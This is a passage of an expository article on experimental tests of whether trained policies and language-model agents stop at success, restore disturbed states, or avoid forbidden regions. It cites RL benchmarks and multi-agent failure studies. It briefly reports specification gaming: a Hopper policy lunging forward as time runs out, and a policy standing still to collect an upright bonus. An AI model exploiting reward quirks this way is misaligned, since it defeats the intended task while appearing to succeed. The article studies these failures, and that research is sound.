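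Pardo and colleagues show the effect on Hopper. One policy, which could observe the remaining time, learned to throw the robot forward as its 300 steps ran out, because that gained some distance. They call this a "photo finish" and note that the robot would fall if the simulation continued. They trained another policy in episodes of only 200 steps and kept the term γv(s′) when time ran out. That policy went on hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. The task was to move forward in both cases, and the difference in behavior comes from how training treated the time limit.

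They also saw a policy learn to stand in one place to collect the bonus for staying upright. It had not achieved anything, so standing still is weak evidence that a policy has finished its task.

### A fair stopping test

An experimenter who controls the training can deal with most of these problems as follows.

1. Before training, add an action that does nothing and charge a little for moving. Adding the action afterwards would not work, because the network would have no trained weights for it.
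2. After training, switch off the rule that ends the episode at success, and let every run continue for the same number of steps.
3. From the moment of success, try three versions: leave the target in place, remove it, or remove it and put another one somewhere else.
4. Run the same policy in episodes that never contain a target.
5. Repeat all of this with control policies that never learned to pursue the target.

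The table shows what three policies would do in the corridor after reaching the lamp at cell 7.

| Policy | Lamp stays lit | Lamp goes out | Lamp goes out and another lights up at cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a lamp once and remembers it | Stays at 7 | Stays at 7 | Stays at 7 |
| Goes to whichever lamp is lit, without memory | Stays at 7 | Does what it does in a corridor with no lamp | Walks to 3 |
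| Always moves right | Walks to 10 | Walks to 10 | Walks to 10 |

The simplest version of the test, leaving the lamp lit, doesn't separate the first two policies. The new lamp does, but what this shows about the type of goal is debatable. The museum robot also sets off again when it sees more litter, and its program treats each piece as a new achievement goal. Before concluding that a policy has failed to stop, the experimenter has to decide whether the second lamp belongs to the old goal or starts a new one.

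The penalty for moving rewards standing still, so it partly produces the behavior the test is meant to detect. The test therefore depends on comparing the policy's movement before and after success in the same run. The penalty doesn't change when the policy succeeds, so a policy that moves until it reaches the lamp and then stops is responding to something about the lamp.

The controls should include several untrained networks. Random weights can make a network favour one action almost everywhere, and if that action is to do nothing, the network will appear to have stopped. The Hopper result also suggests a tougher control, a policy trained on a constant reward. Such a policy may be competent at moving and staying alive, but it has no information about the target. Langosco and colleagues used a comparable baseline for accidental success by working out how often an agent would hit a coin it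 could not see.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model is easier to test in some ways. A program sends the model a task, carries out the tool calls the model writes, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. The model can therefore usually read what it has already done, and it usually has an explicit way to finish, such as calling a "task complete" tool. But the program, the prompt and the model can each end a run, which complicates the test.

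In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 runs from seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, mostly using a language model whose labels matched those of human experts 94 per cent of the time. In one kind, called "unaware of termination conditions", the agents do not recognise when their interaction should end. This kind accounts for 12.4 per cent, and stopping too early accounts for 6.2 per cent. These appear to be shares of the failures rather than of the runs, because the figures for all 14 kinds add up to about 100.

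The breakdown by system is more informative. Cemri and colleagues ran two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the smaller, older CodeLlama-7b, in two systems that imitate a software company. The counts below are out of 100 runs for each combination of model and system.

| Failure | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
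| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |

When the same Qwen model is moved from ChatDev to MetaGPT, the number of runs in which it fails to recognise the end of the task falls from 94 to 3, and the number in which it stops too early rises from 1 to 47. Testing Qwen in only one of these systems would therefore give a misleading picture of whether it tends to stop too late or too early. A likely reason for the difference is that in ChatDev two agents talk until one of them writes a particular phrase that marks the task as complete, while MetaGPT passes work from one role to the next. The model matters too, since CodeLlama fails to recognise the end in 76 runs even in MetaGPT.

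These counts don't show that agents carry on after succeeding. Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of the two systems, and found the termination failure in none of the successful runs and about a tenth of the failed ones. The samples appear small, at about 30 runs per system, but the label seems to apply mainly to agents that keep repeating themselves on an unfinished task instead of giving up.

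More recent models have the same weakness. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 102 software repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as a source folder that the agent cannot write to. They tested eight model configurations in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. For each fault, they defined the point at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs outside help, which comes after about 7.5 steps on average.

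When the fault required outside help, 98.6 per cent of runs reached that point, but 33.5 per cent continued until the budget ran out. When there was no fault, or the fault cleared after a retry, 98.5 per cent of runs ended within the budget. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' terms, these agents generally end a run when they can complete the task, but often lack a working failure condition. The 98.5 per cent figure is only indirect evidence of stopping at success, because a run can end within 80 steps without a correct repair, or long after one.

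Chen and colleagues include one condition that comes closer to the stopping test. The task describes a bug that is already absent from the code, so the success condition is true from the start. The agent should check the behaviour, report the mismatch and finish. In this case, a BDI program would drop the goal immediately after activating it.

### What ended the run?

Many agents stop because a program stops them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits built into common agent software, including caps on turns, repetitions and recursion. Developers sometimes leave these out or put them in the wrong place. In one project, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model requests web searches, with no limit on searches or time. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects for code of this kind and confirmed 68 unbounded loops, which would allow an agent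 to run forever, in 47 of them. This count doesn't measure how often agents actually do so. But without a limit, stopping depends on the model's output, so an experimenter could use such programs to observe whether a model stops on its own.

Prompts and tools also have large effects. Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human and told agents that using it was acceptable. The share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, although even without the tool, agents could finish by reporting their work as unverified. The improvement was large for Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. This difference suggests that training also has some effect. The tool also led a few agents to hand over tasks they could have completed after a retry.

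Cemri and colleagues got the agents in ChatDev to stop at better moments by rewriting the rules for stopping, without changing the underlying model. The agent playing the product chief had been closing discussions with the chief executive too early, so they rewrote the prompts to let only the senior agent end a conversation. The system's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. In another version, the work ended only when the agent playing the technology chief confirmed that the work had passed every review, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds, and the success rate was 40.6 per cent.

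An agent that stops because of what it has found can have the same success rate as one that stops because time is up. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examines this difference in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that call tools for information. The models recognised useless results but rarely stopped because of them, even when told the running count. One such agent, Search-R1, had not learned to stop for this reason from reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome. If calls are not penalised and the agent is told its limit, it can use every call, answer at the last moment and be right just as often. Its stopping point then changes whenever the experimenter changes the budget.

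*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* recommends checking whether, at a fixed step, agents are more likely to stop after a longer series of results they judged useless. An experimenter could test for stopping at success similarly by keeping the prompt, tools and turn limit the same and varying only whether the task is already complete. If the agent is no more likely to stop when the task is complete, something other than success is ending its runs.

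## Does a trained policy restore a state that has been disturbed?

In the corridor, a push distinguished the agent that was keeping itself at the lamp from the one that had already achieved its goal of reaching it. But things without goals can also return to their earlier state after a push, so the experimenter also has to find out why the state was restored.

### The test for the controlled variable

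William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, described a procedure for this in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He called it the test for the controlled variable, and it can be set out in four steps:

1. Guess which variable the system is keeping steady.
2. Disturb that variable, having worked out how far it would move if the system did nothing about it.
3. Compare the expected change with the change that actually occurs. If the two are about equal, the guess was wrong, and the experimenter tries another variable.
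4. If the actual change is much smaller, check that the system's own actions cause the difference.

One of Powers's demonstrations uses two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot above a dot on the table, while the experimenter pulls on the other end. Whenever the experimenter pulls back, the volunteer pulls back too, and the knot hardly moves. Someone watching only the hands might conclude that the volunteer is copying the experimenter. The experimenter could test this by keeping their hand still and pushing the knot directly. The volunteer would bring the knot back if they were controlling its position, but would do nothing if they were only copying the experimenter's hand.

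The test is easier to run on a policy in a simulator than on a person. The experimenter can restart the simulator from exactly the same state as often as necessary, with or without the disturbance, and can replace the policy's actions with any others.

### How feedback shrinks a disturbance

Let x be the temperature of a room, u the part of it that comes from the heater, and d the part that comes from the weather, so that x = u + d. The heater's controller compares the temperature with a set point r, the value at which it is meant to hold the room, and responds in proportion to the error:

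u = K(r − x).

The number K, known as the gain, is the strength of the response. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for x gives

x = (Kr + d) / (1 + K).

A disturbance of size d therefore shifts the temperature by d/(1 + K). If the set point is 20 degrees, K is 9 and d is zero, the room settles at 18 degrees. If the weather then adds 10 degrees, the room settles at 19 degrees. The expected change was 10 degrees, but the actual change is 1 degree because the heater's contribution falls from 18 degrees to 9.

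The experimenter can also calculate K from these numbers. The expected change divided by the actual change is 1 + K, so a ratio of 10 means that K is 9. The room rests at 18 degrees although the set point is 20, because this kind of controller produces heat only when the temperature is below the set point. An observer who assumed that the resting temperature was the target would be wrong by 2 degrees.

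A false reading makes the controller create a real error. If the thermometer reads 10 degrees too high, the controller turns down the heat, and the real temperature drops by 10K/(1 + K), or 9 degrees. The same feedback would cancel nine tenths of a real disturbance. The experimenter can therefore also carry out the fourth step by falsifying a reading, since this should move the real variable only if the system is using that reading to control it.

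The equations describe where the temperature settles, but not how it gets there. Suppose that at each step the heater moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the output given by the formula. If the fraction is 0.05, the temperature starts 10 degrees above its old value, falls to 5.5, 3.25 and then 2.1 degrees above it, and approaches 1. If the fraction is 0.25, the heater overcorrects, and the temperature goes from 10 degrees above its old value to 12.5 below and then 21.25 above. Both controllers have the same set point and the same K. The second responds to every error, but too strongly, so an experimenter who looked only at the size of the deviations would wrongly conclude that it was not maintaining anything.

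### Other reasons a state might come back

A disturbed state can return without the policy's help, as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. An experimenter who included the bowl's shape when calculating the expected change would find no difference between the expected and observed results. Mistakes are easier to make in a complicated simulator, where some variables settle on their own. A simple precaution is to record the policy's actions in an undisturbed run and replay them in a disturbed one. The replayed actions can't respond to the disturbance, so if the state still returns, the policy's responses were not needed.

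A policy without memory that returns to the lamp after a push may simply be reaching its target again. Its behavior once back at the lamp is more informative, since a policy whose training episodes all ended there might walk on to the wall. The experimenter should therefore push the policy several times and require it to return and stay each time. If it does, "reaches the lamp whenever it is elsewhere" and "keeps itself at the lamp" predict the same responses to a push, and an observer has little reason to prefer either description. The result means more for a policy with memory, which could have stopped returning to the lamp after first reaching it.

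A policy may also have learned a separate response to each disturbance in its training. The formula u = K(r − x) uses only the error, so it works whether the warmth comes from sunshine or from a crowded party. A policy that had learned "when the sun shines, turn the heater down by half" would pass a test with sunshine but fail one with a party. To tell the two policies apart, the experimenter needs disturbances of a new kind as well as a new size.

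A policy that fails a test with a bigger disturbance may lack the goal of restoring the state, or it may have reached the limit of its power, as any controller can. The heater in the example can't cool the room. Once the weather contributes more than 20 degrees, the heater is off, and the room warms by a full degree for every further degree the weather adds.

### Before or after the disturbance

The heater maintains a state reactively. *On Proactivity and Maintenance Goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) argued that agent programs should also maintain states proactively, as the Mars rover does when it predicts that its charge will run too low. The paper covers declared goals, where a programmer can write the prediction into the program. With a trained policy, the experimenter has to look for signs of prediction in the behaviour.

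Suppose the controller in the feedback formula also receives a weather forecast, f, and subtracts it from its output, so that u = K(r − x) − f. The temperature then shifts by (d − f)/(1 + K). If the forecast is right, the shift is zero, which is impossible for a controller that uses only the error in this way. If the forecast is for 10 degrees of warming that doesn't happen, the room ends up 1 degree too cold.

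An experimenter can distinguish reactive from proactive policies by giving a warning without the disturbance. A reactive policy carries on as before, while a proactive one prepares for the disturbance and so disturbs the state it is maintaining. The test requires that training gave the policy a reason to use the warning. A policy that never saw a warning followed by a disturbance may ignore the signal, even though it could have learned to prepare.

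Proactive maintenance also helps classify the memoryless policy. Suppose there is a handle beside the lamp, and the wind can't blow away an agent that holds it. An agent that grips the handle when it sees the wind coming is protecting a state it hasn't lost. The goal "reach the lamp again" doesn't explain this, because an agent that only goes to the lamp whenever it is elsewhere has no use for the handle.

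### Pushing a cart-pole

Cart-pole is a standard control problem in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top of it. The policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. This makes it a good subject for Powers's test, because an upright pole is the opposite of a ball in a bowl. Without help it falls, so a policy that keeps it up for long must be doing so through its actions. (Another way to describe the task is as avoiding a fall.)

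Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained policies to hold a cart at the centre of its track with its pole upright. They trained the policies without disturbances but started each episode from a different random state. They then tested the trained policies while disturbing the forces the policies applied to the cart, disturbing the readings the policies received, and tapping the pole with a simulated force. Some disturbances were brief, some were constant and others came in waves. Each test result was an average over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps.

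Policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave the best result. Their score stayed almost ideal when a constant extra force of up to about 5 newtons acted on the cart. This is fairly good evidence of feedback, because the force was new to the policies and they had to keep opposing it. A brief push would give weaker evidence, because it may only leave the cart and pole in a state much like one of the random starting states, from which the policies had already learned to recover.

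The policies coped much worse with forces on the pole. They also failed quickly when the error in their readings followed a repeating wave, although a false reading of any size had no significant effect if it lasted only two steps. This fits the thermometer calculation, in which a false reading has to last long enough for the controller to act on it.

A second set of tests shows how much depends on training. Glossop and colleagues trained some PPO policies on the standard cart-pole and others on cart-poles with widely varying pole length, pole mass and cart mass. Pole length, for example, ranged from a fifth of the standard length to six times that length. The table gives the average error, measured as root-mean-square distance from the goal state.

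| Test | Trained on the standard cart-pole | Trained on widely varied cart-poles |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.179 | 0.276 |
| Noise in readings and actions | 2.531 | 0.347 |
| Pole and cart parameters 1.5 times the standard | 17.272 | 0.181 |
| Pole and cart parameters 8 times the standard | 6.876 | 3.638 |
| Tapping force on the pole | 20.582 | 1.511 |

Judged only on undisturbed episodes, the first policy is slightly better. But the tapping force makes its error more than a hundred times larger, and the second policy's only five to six times larger. The second policy was not trained with a tapping force, so it can't have memorised a response to one. The variation in its training seems to have taught it corrections that work for many causes of error.

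Training against disturbances directly gave less consistent results. In a method called RARL, a second network learns to push the pole over while the policy trains. At one opponent strength, this reduced the error under a random tapping force from about 20 to 8, but raised the error with no disturbance from 0.2 to 3.0. A related method, RAP, trained policies against several opponents that interfered with the policy's own actions, and gave almost no protection against taps on the pole. Adding random noise during training generally made performance worse, even after two million steps. When Glossop and colleagues moved from the cart-pole to a simulated drone that had to follow a circle, varied training no longer had an obvious advantage.

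All of these tests measure performance, which isn't quite what Powers's test requires. The error combines the cart's position and speed with the pole's angle and angular speed. A policy might keep the pole upright while letting the cart drift, in which case the pole's angle would be a controlled variable but the cart's position would not. To find out, an experimenter would have to disturb the angle and the position separately and report the shift in each.

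### Chemical reactors

Engineers who run chemical plants hold quantities steady with a standard device, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The proportional part is the formula K(r − x). The integral part adds up past errors, so even a small error eventually produces a large correction. This removes the kind of gap that left the room at 18 degrees. The derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings.

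*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compared two learned policies on a simulated reactor. In the plain policy, a neural network set the cooling temperature and inflow directly. In the hybrid, a smaller network adjusted the settings of two PID controllers at each step, and the controllers set the temperature and inflow. Both policies had to hold the product concentration and liquid volume at given set points.

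The disturbance was a sudden change in the concentration of the incoming chemical, which neither policy could measure directly. Both policies trained with changes to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 moles per cubic metre, and the test used 1.75. On a scale where zero is perfect, the hybrid scored −1.38 and the plain policy −1.76. According to Bloor and colleagues, the plain policy had learned a compromise that kept the controlled concentration off its set point both before and after the disturbance. They attribute this to conditions outside its training, but 1.75 lies between values it had trained on, so their explanation is weaker than they suggest. They give no score for an ordinary PID controller in this test, so it isn't clear how much the hybrid's network contributed.

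The hybrid is useful for checking the test itself, because its set point is written into it. Part of the policy compares the concentration with a target and acts on the difference, whatever its network learned. Yet in another experiment the hybrid failed to hold that target. At high temperatures a second reaction starts to use up the product, so extra heat lowers the concentration instead of raising it, and a correction in the usual direction makes the error worse. The hybrid became unstable in this region, as did an ordinary PID controller, and it recovered only after Bloor and colleagues included the region in its training. A failure to restore a state is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no maintenance goal, even when the disturbance is modest.

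*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a later study from an overlapping team, tested policies both inside and outside the range they were trained on. The task was to hold a reactor at 340 kelvin while the temperature of the incoming liquid jumped from 350 kelvin to another value for a third of the episode. In training, this value lay between 330 and 370 kelvin. Two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, produced one policy each. The scores below measure how far each policy fell short of an ideal controller.

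| Policy | Shortfall within the trained range | Shortfall at 375 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 76.58 | 525.08 |
| DDPG | 138.97 | 408.3 |

The SAC policy did better than the DDPG policy inside the training range and worse outside it, where it reacted so aggressively that the reactor's temperature spiked. Some increase in the shortfall is expected at 375, because it is a bigger disturbance than any in training. If a controller's error grows in proportion to the disturbance and the score depends on the squared error, the shortfall should be about 4.7 times larger at 375 than on average within the range. It was nearly 7 times larger for SAC and about 3 times larger for DDPG. By this rough standard, only SAC did worse outside the range than the larger disturbance would explain. The comparison is imprecise because both policies were noticeably off target throughout, even before the disturbance.

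Two details of the set-up affect what the scores mean. The policies could apparently observe the incoming temperature, so they could have learned a response to each temperature instead of a response to the error. The ideal controller knew the future disturbances as well as the reactor's equations, which made it a proactive maintainer. The policies' shortfall against it therefore includes whatever it gained by preparing in advance, which a purely reactive policy could not match.

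### Language models that have to hold a quantity steady

Language models are convenient to test because an experimenter can state a maintenance goal in the prompt. But if the model then restores the state after a disturbance, it may only be following its instructions, so the result doesn't show that training gave it a maintenance goal of its own.

In an early test of this kind, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) put groups of language-model agents in charge of a shared stock of fish, which they had to avoid exhausting over twelve months. In the default version, all seven openly available models tested, from the Llama and Mistral families, lasted only one month. These models are now old, and the stock collapsed too soon to show whether they would have restored it after a setback. Using groups also complicates the test, since one restrained agent can't save the fish if the others keep catching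 them.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the other agents. It tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, in ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In the simplest maintenance task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. At each step it chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the quantity, and a random fluctuation then moved it up or down. Both models rarely failed. They consumed when the quantity was low and waited when it was too high.

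When asked to keep two quantities near a target of 100, both models sometimes let one rise far above it. The quantities were independent, so this was the first task done twice. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini managed both for about 40 steps and then kept consuming more of the second, which finished 227 above its target. In another trial, the second quantity finished 10,978 above its target. In the published extracts from that trial, the first quantity stayed within 10 of its target, and the model was still correcting a shortfall in it at the last step. On Powers's test, the first quantity would count as controlled and the second would not, although the prompt asked for the same thing for both.

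Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that failures often came after a period of competent behaviour, and well before the history of the run had nearly filled the models' context windows. A test of ten or twenty steps would therefore have missed many of them. They don't give overall failure rates, because they aimed to show what the failures look like, but they published the full logs, from which other researchers could count them.

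The models could raise a quantity but had no action that lowered it. When a value was too high, the right response was to do nothing and let the fluctuations bring it down. Only shortfalls therefore test whether the model's own actions restore the state. For an excess, the experimenter can check only whether the model stops adding to it, and these models kept adding.

Two further tasks produced related failures. When the models harvested a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to regrow well. GPT-4o-mini let the stock reach its maximum and then took too little, cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4. When the task was to build up two quantities evenly, both models tended to put everything into one. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one trial with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. Adding a hint about balance to the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

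Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one measure ever higher at the expense of everything else. One of their hypotheses is that the models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. Another is that the models imitate their own recent actions, which remain in the prompt. The most extreme trial looks more like imitation. From step 31, the amounts that GPT-4o-mini chose for the second quantity were 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and they kept rising in fives, with a few interruptions, until they reached 325. Continuing a number sequence would produce these even steps, and there is no obvious reason why maximising would.

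An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing the model's earlier choices from its input. The model would still have the current values and the instructions, which are all it needs to choose well. If the second quantity then stayed near its target, the model would have been capable of maintaining both quantities all along, and the record of its earlier choices would have been the disturbance that prevented it from doing so.

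## Does a trained policy avoid a boundary, or just never reach it?

An avoidance goal is hard to demonstrate because success means that something doesn't happen. A policy that has stayed out of a region for a thousand episodes may be avoiding it, or may never have had occasion to enter it. Avoidance also overlaps with maintenance, since "always not q" is the formula for maintaining ¬q. The experimenter therefore has to say how avoiding a region would look different from maintaining a position outside it.

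### Holding a point and keeping out of a region

Counting violations doesn't help with the second problem, because the same events are violations under both descriptions. Researchers who design safety tasks use whichever description is convenient. *CRAX* (2026), a collection of such tasks, includes hazard constraints, which penalize a policy for hitting an obstacle or entering a hazardous region, and boundary constraints, which penalize it for leaving a permitted region. If the hazardous region is everything outside the permitted one, the two constraints forbid the same thing.

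The policy's corrections may be more informative. A controller with a set point pushes back from both sides, while a policy that only keeps out of a region has no reason to push until it gets near the edge. Let x be a robot's position on a line, and let m(x) be its average movement when it starts from x. The two patterns are:

- **Holding the point r:** m(x) = −k(x − r), where k is the strength of the correction. The robot moves towards r from either side.
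- **Keeping out of the region beyond L:** m(x) is zero up to L − w and negative between L − w and L, where w is the width of a safety margin.

If r is 5, the robot moves right when it starts at 2 and left when it starts at 7. If L is 9 and w is 1, it doesn't move in either case.

This difference in behaviour is real, but it doesn't quite match the two categories. A heating controller that keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees has nothing to do at 19 or 21, yet programmers would still call its goal maintenance. A policy that avoids two cliffs on a windy ridge may head for the midpoint from both sides, because that is the safest place to be. The curve therefore separates goals that concern a single point from goals that allow a range of states. In ordinary speech, people tend to say "maintain" when few states are acceptable and "avoid" when few are forbidden, so the curve will often agree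 with the usual label, but the label then depends only on the goal's content.

### Two descriptions of cart-pole

In the most common version of cart-pole, the policy earns one point per step, and the episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. "Keep the pole upright" and "do not let the pole pass 12 degrees" both describe this task. The reward can't favour either description, because a step with the pole at 11 degrees earns the same point as a step with it vertical. Without random disturbances, a policy that lets the pole rock from side to side can earn as much as one that keeps it still. (Glossop and colleagues measured distance from a central, upright state, and a reward based on that distance would favour centring.)

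An experimenter can tell the two kinds of policy apart by releasing the pole at rest at various angles well inside the limit and recording the average push over the next ten steps. A policy that centres the pole should already be moving the cart under it at 1 or 2 degrees, while one that acts only near the edge should wait until the pole gets there. With the usual dimensions, a pole released at 1 degree takes about 35 steps to reach 9 degrees if the pushes on the cart cancel out, and the cart can still catch it there, so there is time to see the difference. The experimenter needs the average because the standard version has no action that does nothing, so a policy with no preference would have to alternate between left and right.

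The pole's angle is still awkward to test, because a leaning pole falls further unless the cart accelerates, so any successful policy must soon respond to the angle. The cart's position is easier to test because the pole can stay upright with the cart almost anywhere on the track. If the experimenter starts the cart 1 unit to the right of centre, a policy that holds it at the centre will bring it back, while a policy that only avoids the ends can leave it where it is.

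Even a policy that returns to the centre may be either holding that position or avoiding the ends, because the centre is the point farthest from both. To tell these apart, the experimenter could train a second group of policies on a track that ends 1 unit to the left of the starting point and 4 units to the right. If these policies settle near the new midpoint, about 1.5 units to the right of the start, they are probably keeping their distance from the ends. If they return to the starting point after a push, they are more likely to be holding that position.

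### Three reasons for staying out

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a hall from its charger to a door hundreds of times and never drives over a rug. It may have a goal of avoiding the rug, but there are at least three other explanations.

A policy may stay off the rug only because its route lies elsewhere. The control for this is to put the rug across the shortest path and leave a longer way round. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a test of this form. An agent learns in a grid with a clear path, then faces a version with obstacles in four cells along its best route.

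A detour alone doesn't show that the robot is avoiding the rug, because the robot may take the same detour when the rug is gone. In *ProDapt* (2025), some policies trained to imitate a human operator drifted diagonally to the right until an obstacle stopped them, then followed its edge. They drifted the same way when there was no obstacle. The experimenter therefore needs runs with and without the region. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) makes this comparison on a real robot arm, recording the paths of one policy with no obstacle, with fixed obstacles, and with an object that interferes from the side or vertically.

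**The robot cannot get onto the rug.** The edge may be too high for its wheels. To check, the experimenter can set a destination on the rug and see whether the robot reaches it. This check should take place in the same hall as the avoidance test, because skill in one place doesn't always transfer to another. *IndustryNav* (2025) tested navigation policies in simulated warehouses and found that success on new routes through familiar warehouses can overstate a policy's ability in unfamiliar ones.

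Limited ability can also make a policy enter a region that it would otherwise avoid. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) tested a walking robot on the same ten pairs of starting points and destinations in three settings. The robot had no collisions with solid obstacles like those in its training, two with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out, and four with thin tubes hung at head height. The experimenters chose the hanging tubes because the robot's laser sensor can hardly detect them, so these collisions are weak evidence about its goals. Adding a safety filter that corrects the policy's commands eliminated collisions in all three settings, although the robot took longer to reach its destination around the unfamiliar obstacles. An experimenter who wants to know what the policy has learned should switch such a filter off, because the filter may be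 what prevents the collisions.

**Entry hinders another goal.** The rug may slow the robot down, in which case a robot whose only goal is to arrive quickly would also go round it. Its avoidance would be instrumental, as when a game-playing agent jumps over obstacles because hitting one would keep it from the coin. The control is to remove the consequence, here by using a rug that looks the same but doesn't slow the wheels.

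In the game tasks of *HASARD* (2025), the penalty for entering a region can vary while the region stays the same. In one task, the agent collects items on platforms surrounded by lava. In the "soft" version, lava reduces the agent's health, but the agent can still cross it to reach items. In the "hard" version, any contact ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more items. A policy that avoids lava only in the hard version may be pursuing only the items.

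Removing the consequence after training gives a less certain result. If the policy begins to cross the lava, its avoidance probably depended on the damage. If it stays away, it may have an avoidance goal, or it may have had no way to find out that the lava is now harmless. A policy without memory will keep responding to the sight of lava as it learned to in training. A better design would vary the damage during training and indicate it visibly, such as by the lava's colour. The experimenter could then test whether the policy also stays out of lava whose colour shows that it is harmless.

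### Changing the size of an obstacle

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets past two pillars, each with a radius of 30 millimetres. The policy observed the position and speed of the arm's tip and the location of the target, but not the pillars. The simulation let the tip pass through a pillar but deducted 0.2 points for each step it spent inside one, in addition to the 0.05 points deducted for every step.

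This reward gives the policy no reason to keep more than the minimum distance. Hao therefore trained other policies with an additional charge that begins 80 millimetres from a pillar's surface. At a distance of d millimetres, the charge is proportional to

((80 − d) / 80)².

It is largest at the surface, falls to a quarter of that at 40 millimetres, and is zero at 80. After training, Hao enlarged the pillars. The table shows how often the arm reached its target without touching a pillar.

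| Reward in training | Average closest distance at the trained size | Safe arrivals, radius 30 mm | Radius 40 mm | Radius 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 plus the charge for coming close | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

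The four groups' collision rates were within five percentage points of each other at the trained pillar size and differed more only with larger pillars. With the original penalty alone, the collision rate was 30 per cent at a radius of 35 millimetres and 90 per cent at 55. With the additional penalty, it stayed below 6 per cent throughout.

Making the collision penalty 25 times as large didn't widen the margin, and making it 50 times as large did so in only a few training runs. A policy can therefore pass very close to a region even when entering it was heavily penalised. This is consistent with □¬q, which holds whether a run misses a pillar by a millimetre or a metre. The distance a policy keeps helps predict what happens when the hazard grows, but a small distance doesn't show that the policy lacks an avoidance goal.

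The most careful policies in this experiment also fail an important control. They couldn't see the pillars, so they followed the same path whatever the pillars' size, and would have followed it even if Hao had moved or removed the pillars. An observer could reasonably say that they avoid two places, but not that they avoid pillars. Hao found that the additional penalty also helped policies that could observe the pillars, and those would be better subjects for a test of avoidance.

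### Changing which regions are forbidden

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares policies that receive their instructions as LTL formulas. In one environment, a robot moves among coloured regions. One instruction is to visit blue or magenta, then yellow, and to stay out of green until both visits are done. The regions are in new places in every episode, so a fixed route can't explain success. Other instructions send the robot to green, so we can check separately whether it can get there.

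The table gives the share of runs in which each method's policies entered a forbidden region, first with instructions like those in training and then with new ones. The last two columns give the average length of the successful runs.

| Method | Violations, familiar instructions | Violations, new instructions | Steps, familiar | Steps, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 21% | 40% | 406 | 824 |
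| GCRL-LTL | 9% | 11% | 378 | 726 |
| RAD-embeddings | 6% | 15% | 367 | 715 |
| DeepLTL | 9% | 13% | 273 | 565 |
| GenZ-LTL | 1% | 1% | 253 | 499 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of representing unfamiliar formulas. Some of it may instead occur because the new instructions take about twice as long to carry out, which gives the robot about twice as many chances to enter a forbidden region. For every method except RAD-embeddings, violations at most roughly doubled, so violations per step may not have increased. This check is rough because the step counts leave out the failed runs.

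Endless tasks show a similar pattern. One type of instruction combines maintenance with avoidance by requiring the robot to eventually stay in yellow for good and never enter green, blue or magenta. GCRL-LTL broke this rule in 23 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 17 per cent. When the robot instead had to keep travelling between two regions while avoiding two others, the rates rose to 46 and 34 per cent. It had fewer colours to avoid but spent more time moving past them. Violation rates are therefore hard to compare unless the experimenter also reports how often each policy could have entered a forbidden region.

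GenZ-LTL, which Guo also helped develop, kept violations to 4 per cent in both tasks. It treats safety as a separate constraint during training instead of as another part of the instruction, and *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which introduced the method, attributes the low violation rate to this separation. But in all of these experiments the instruction states the avoidance goal, as the language models' prompts stated the maintenance goals. The results show how reliably a policy carries out a stated avoidance goal, and a policy that has to infer what to avoid from rewards may do worse.

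### Avoidance with a budget

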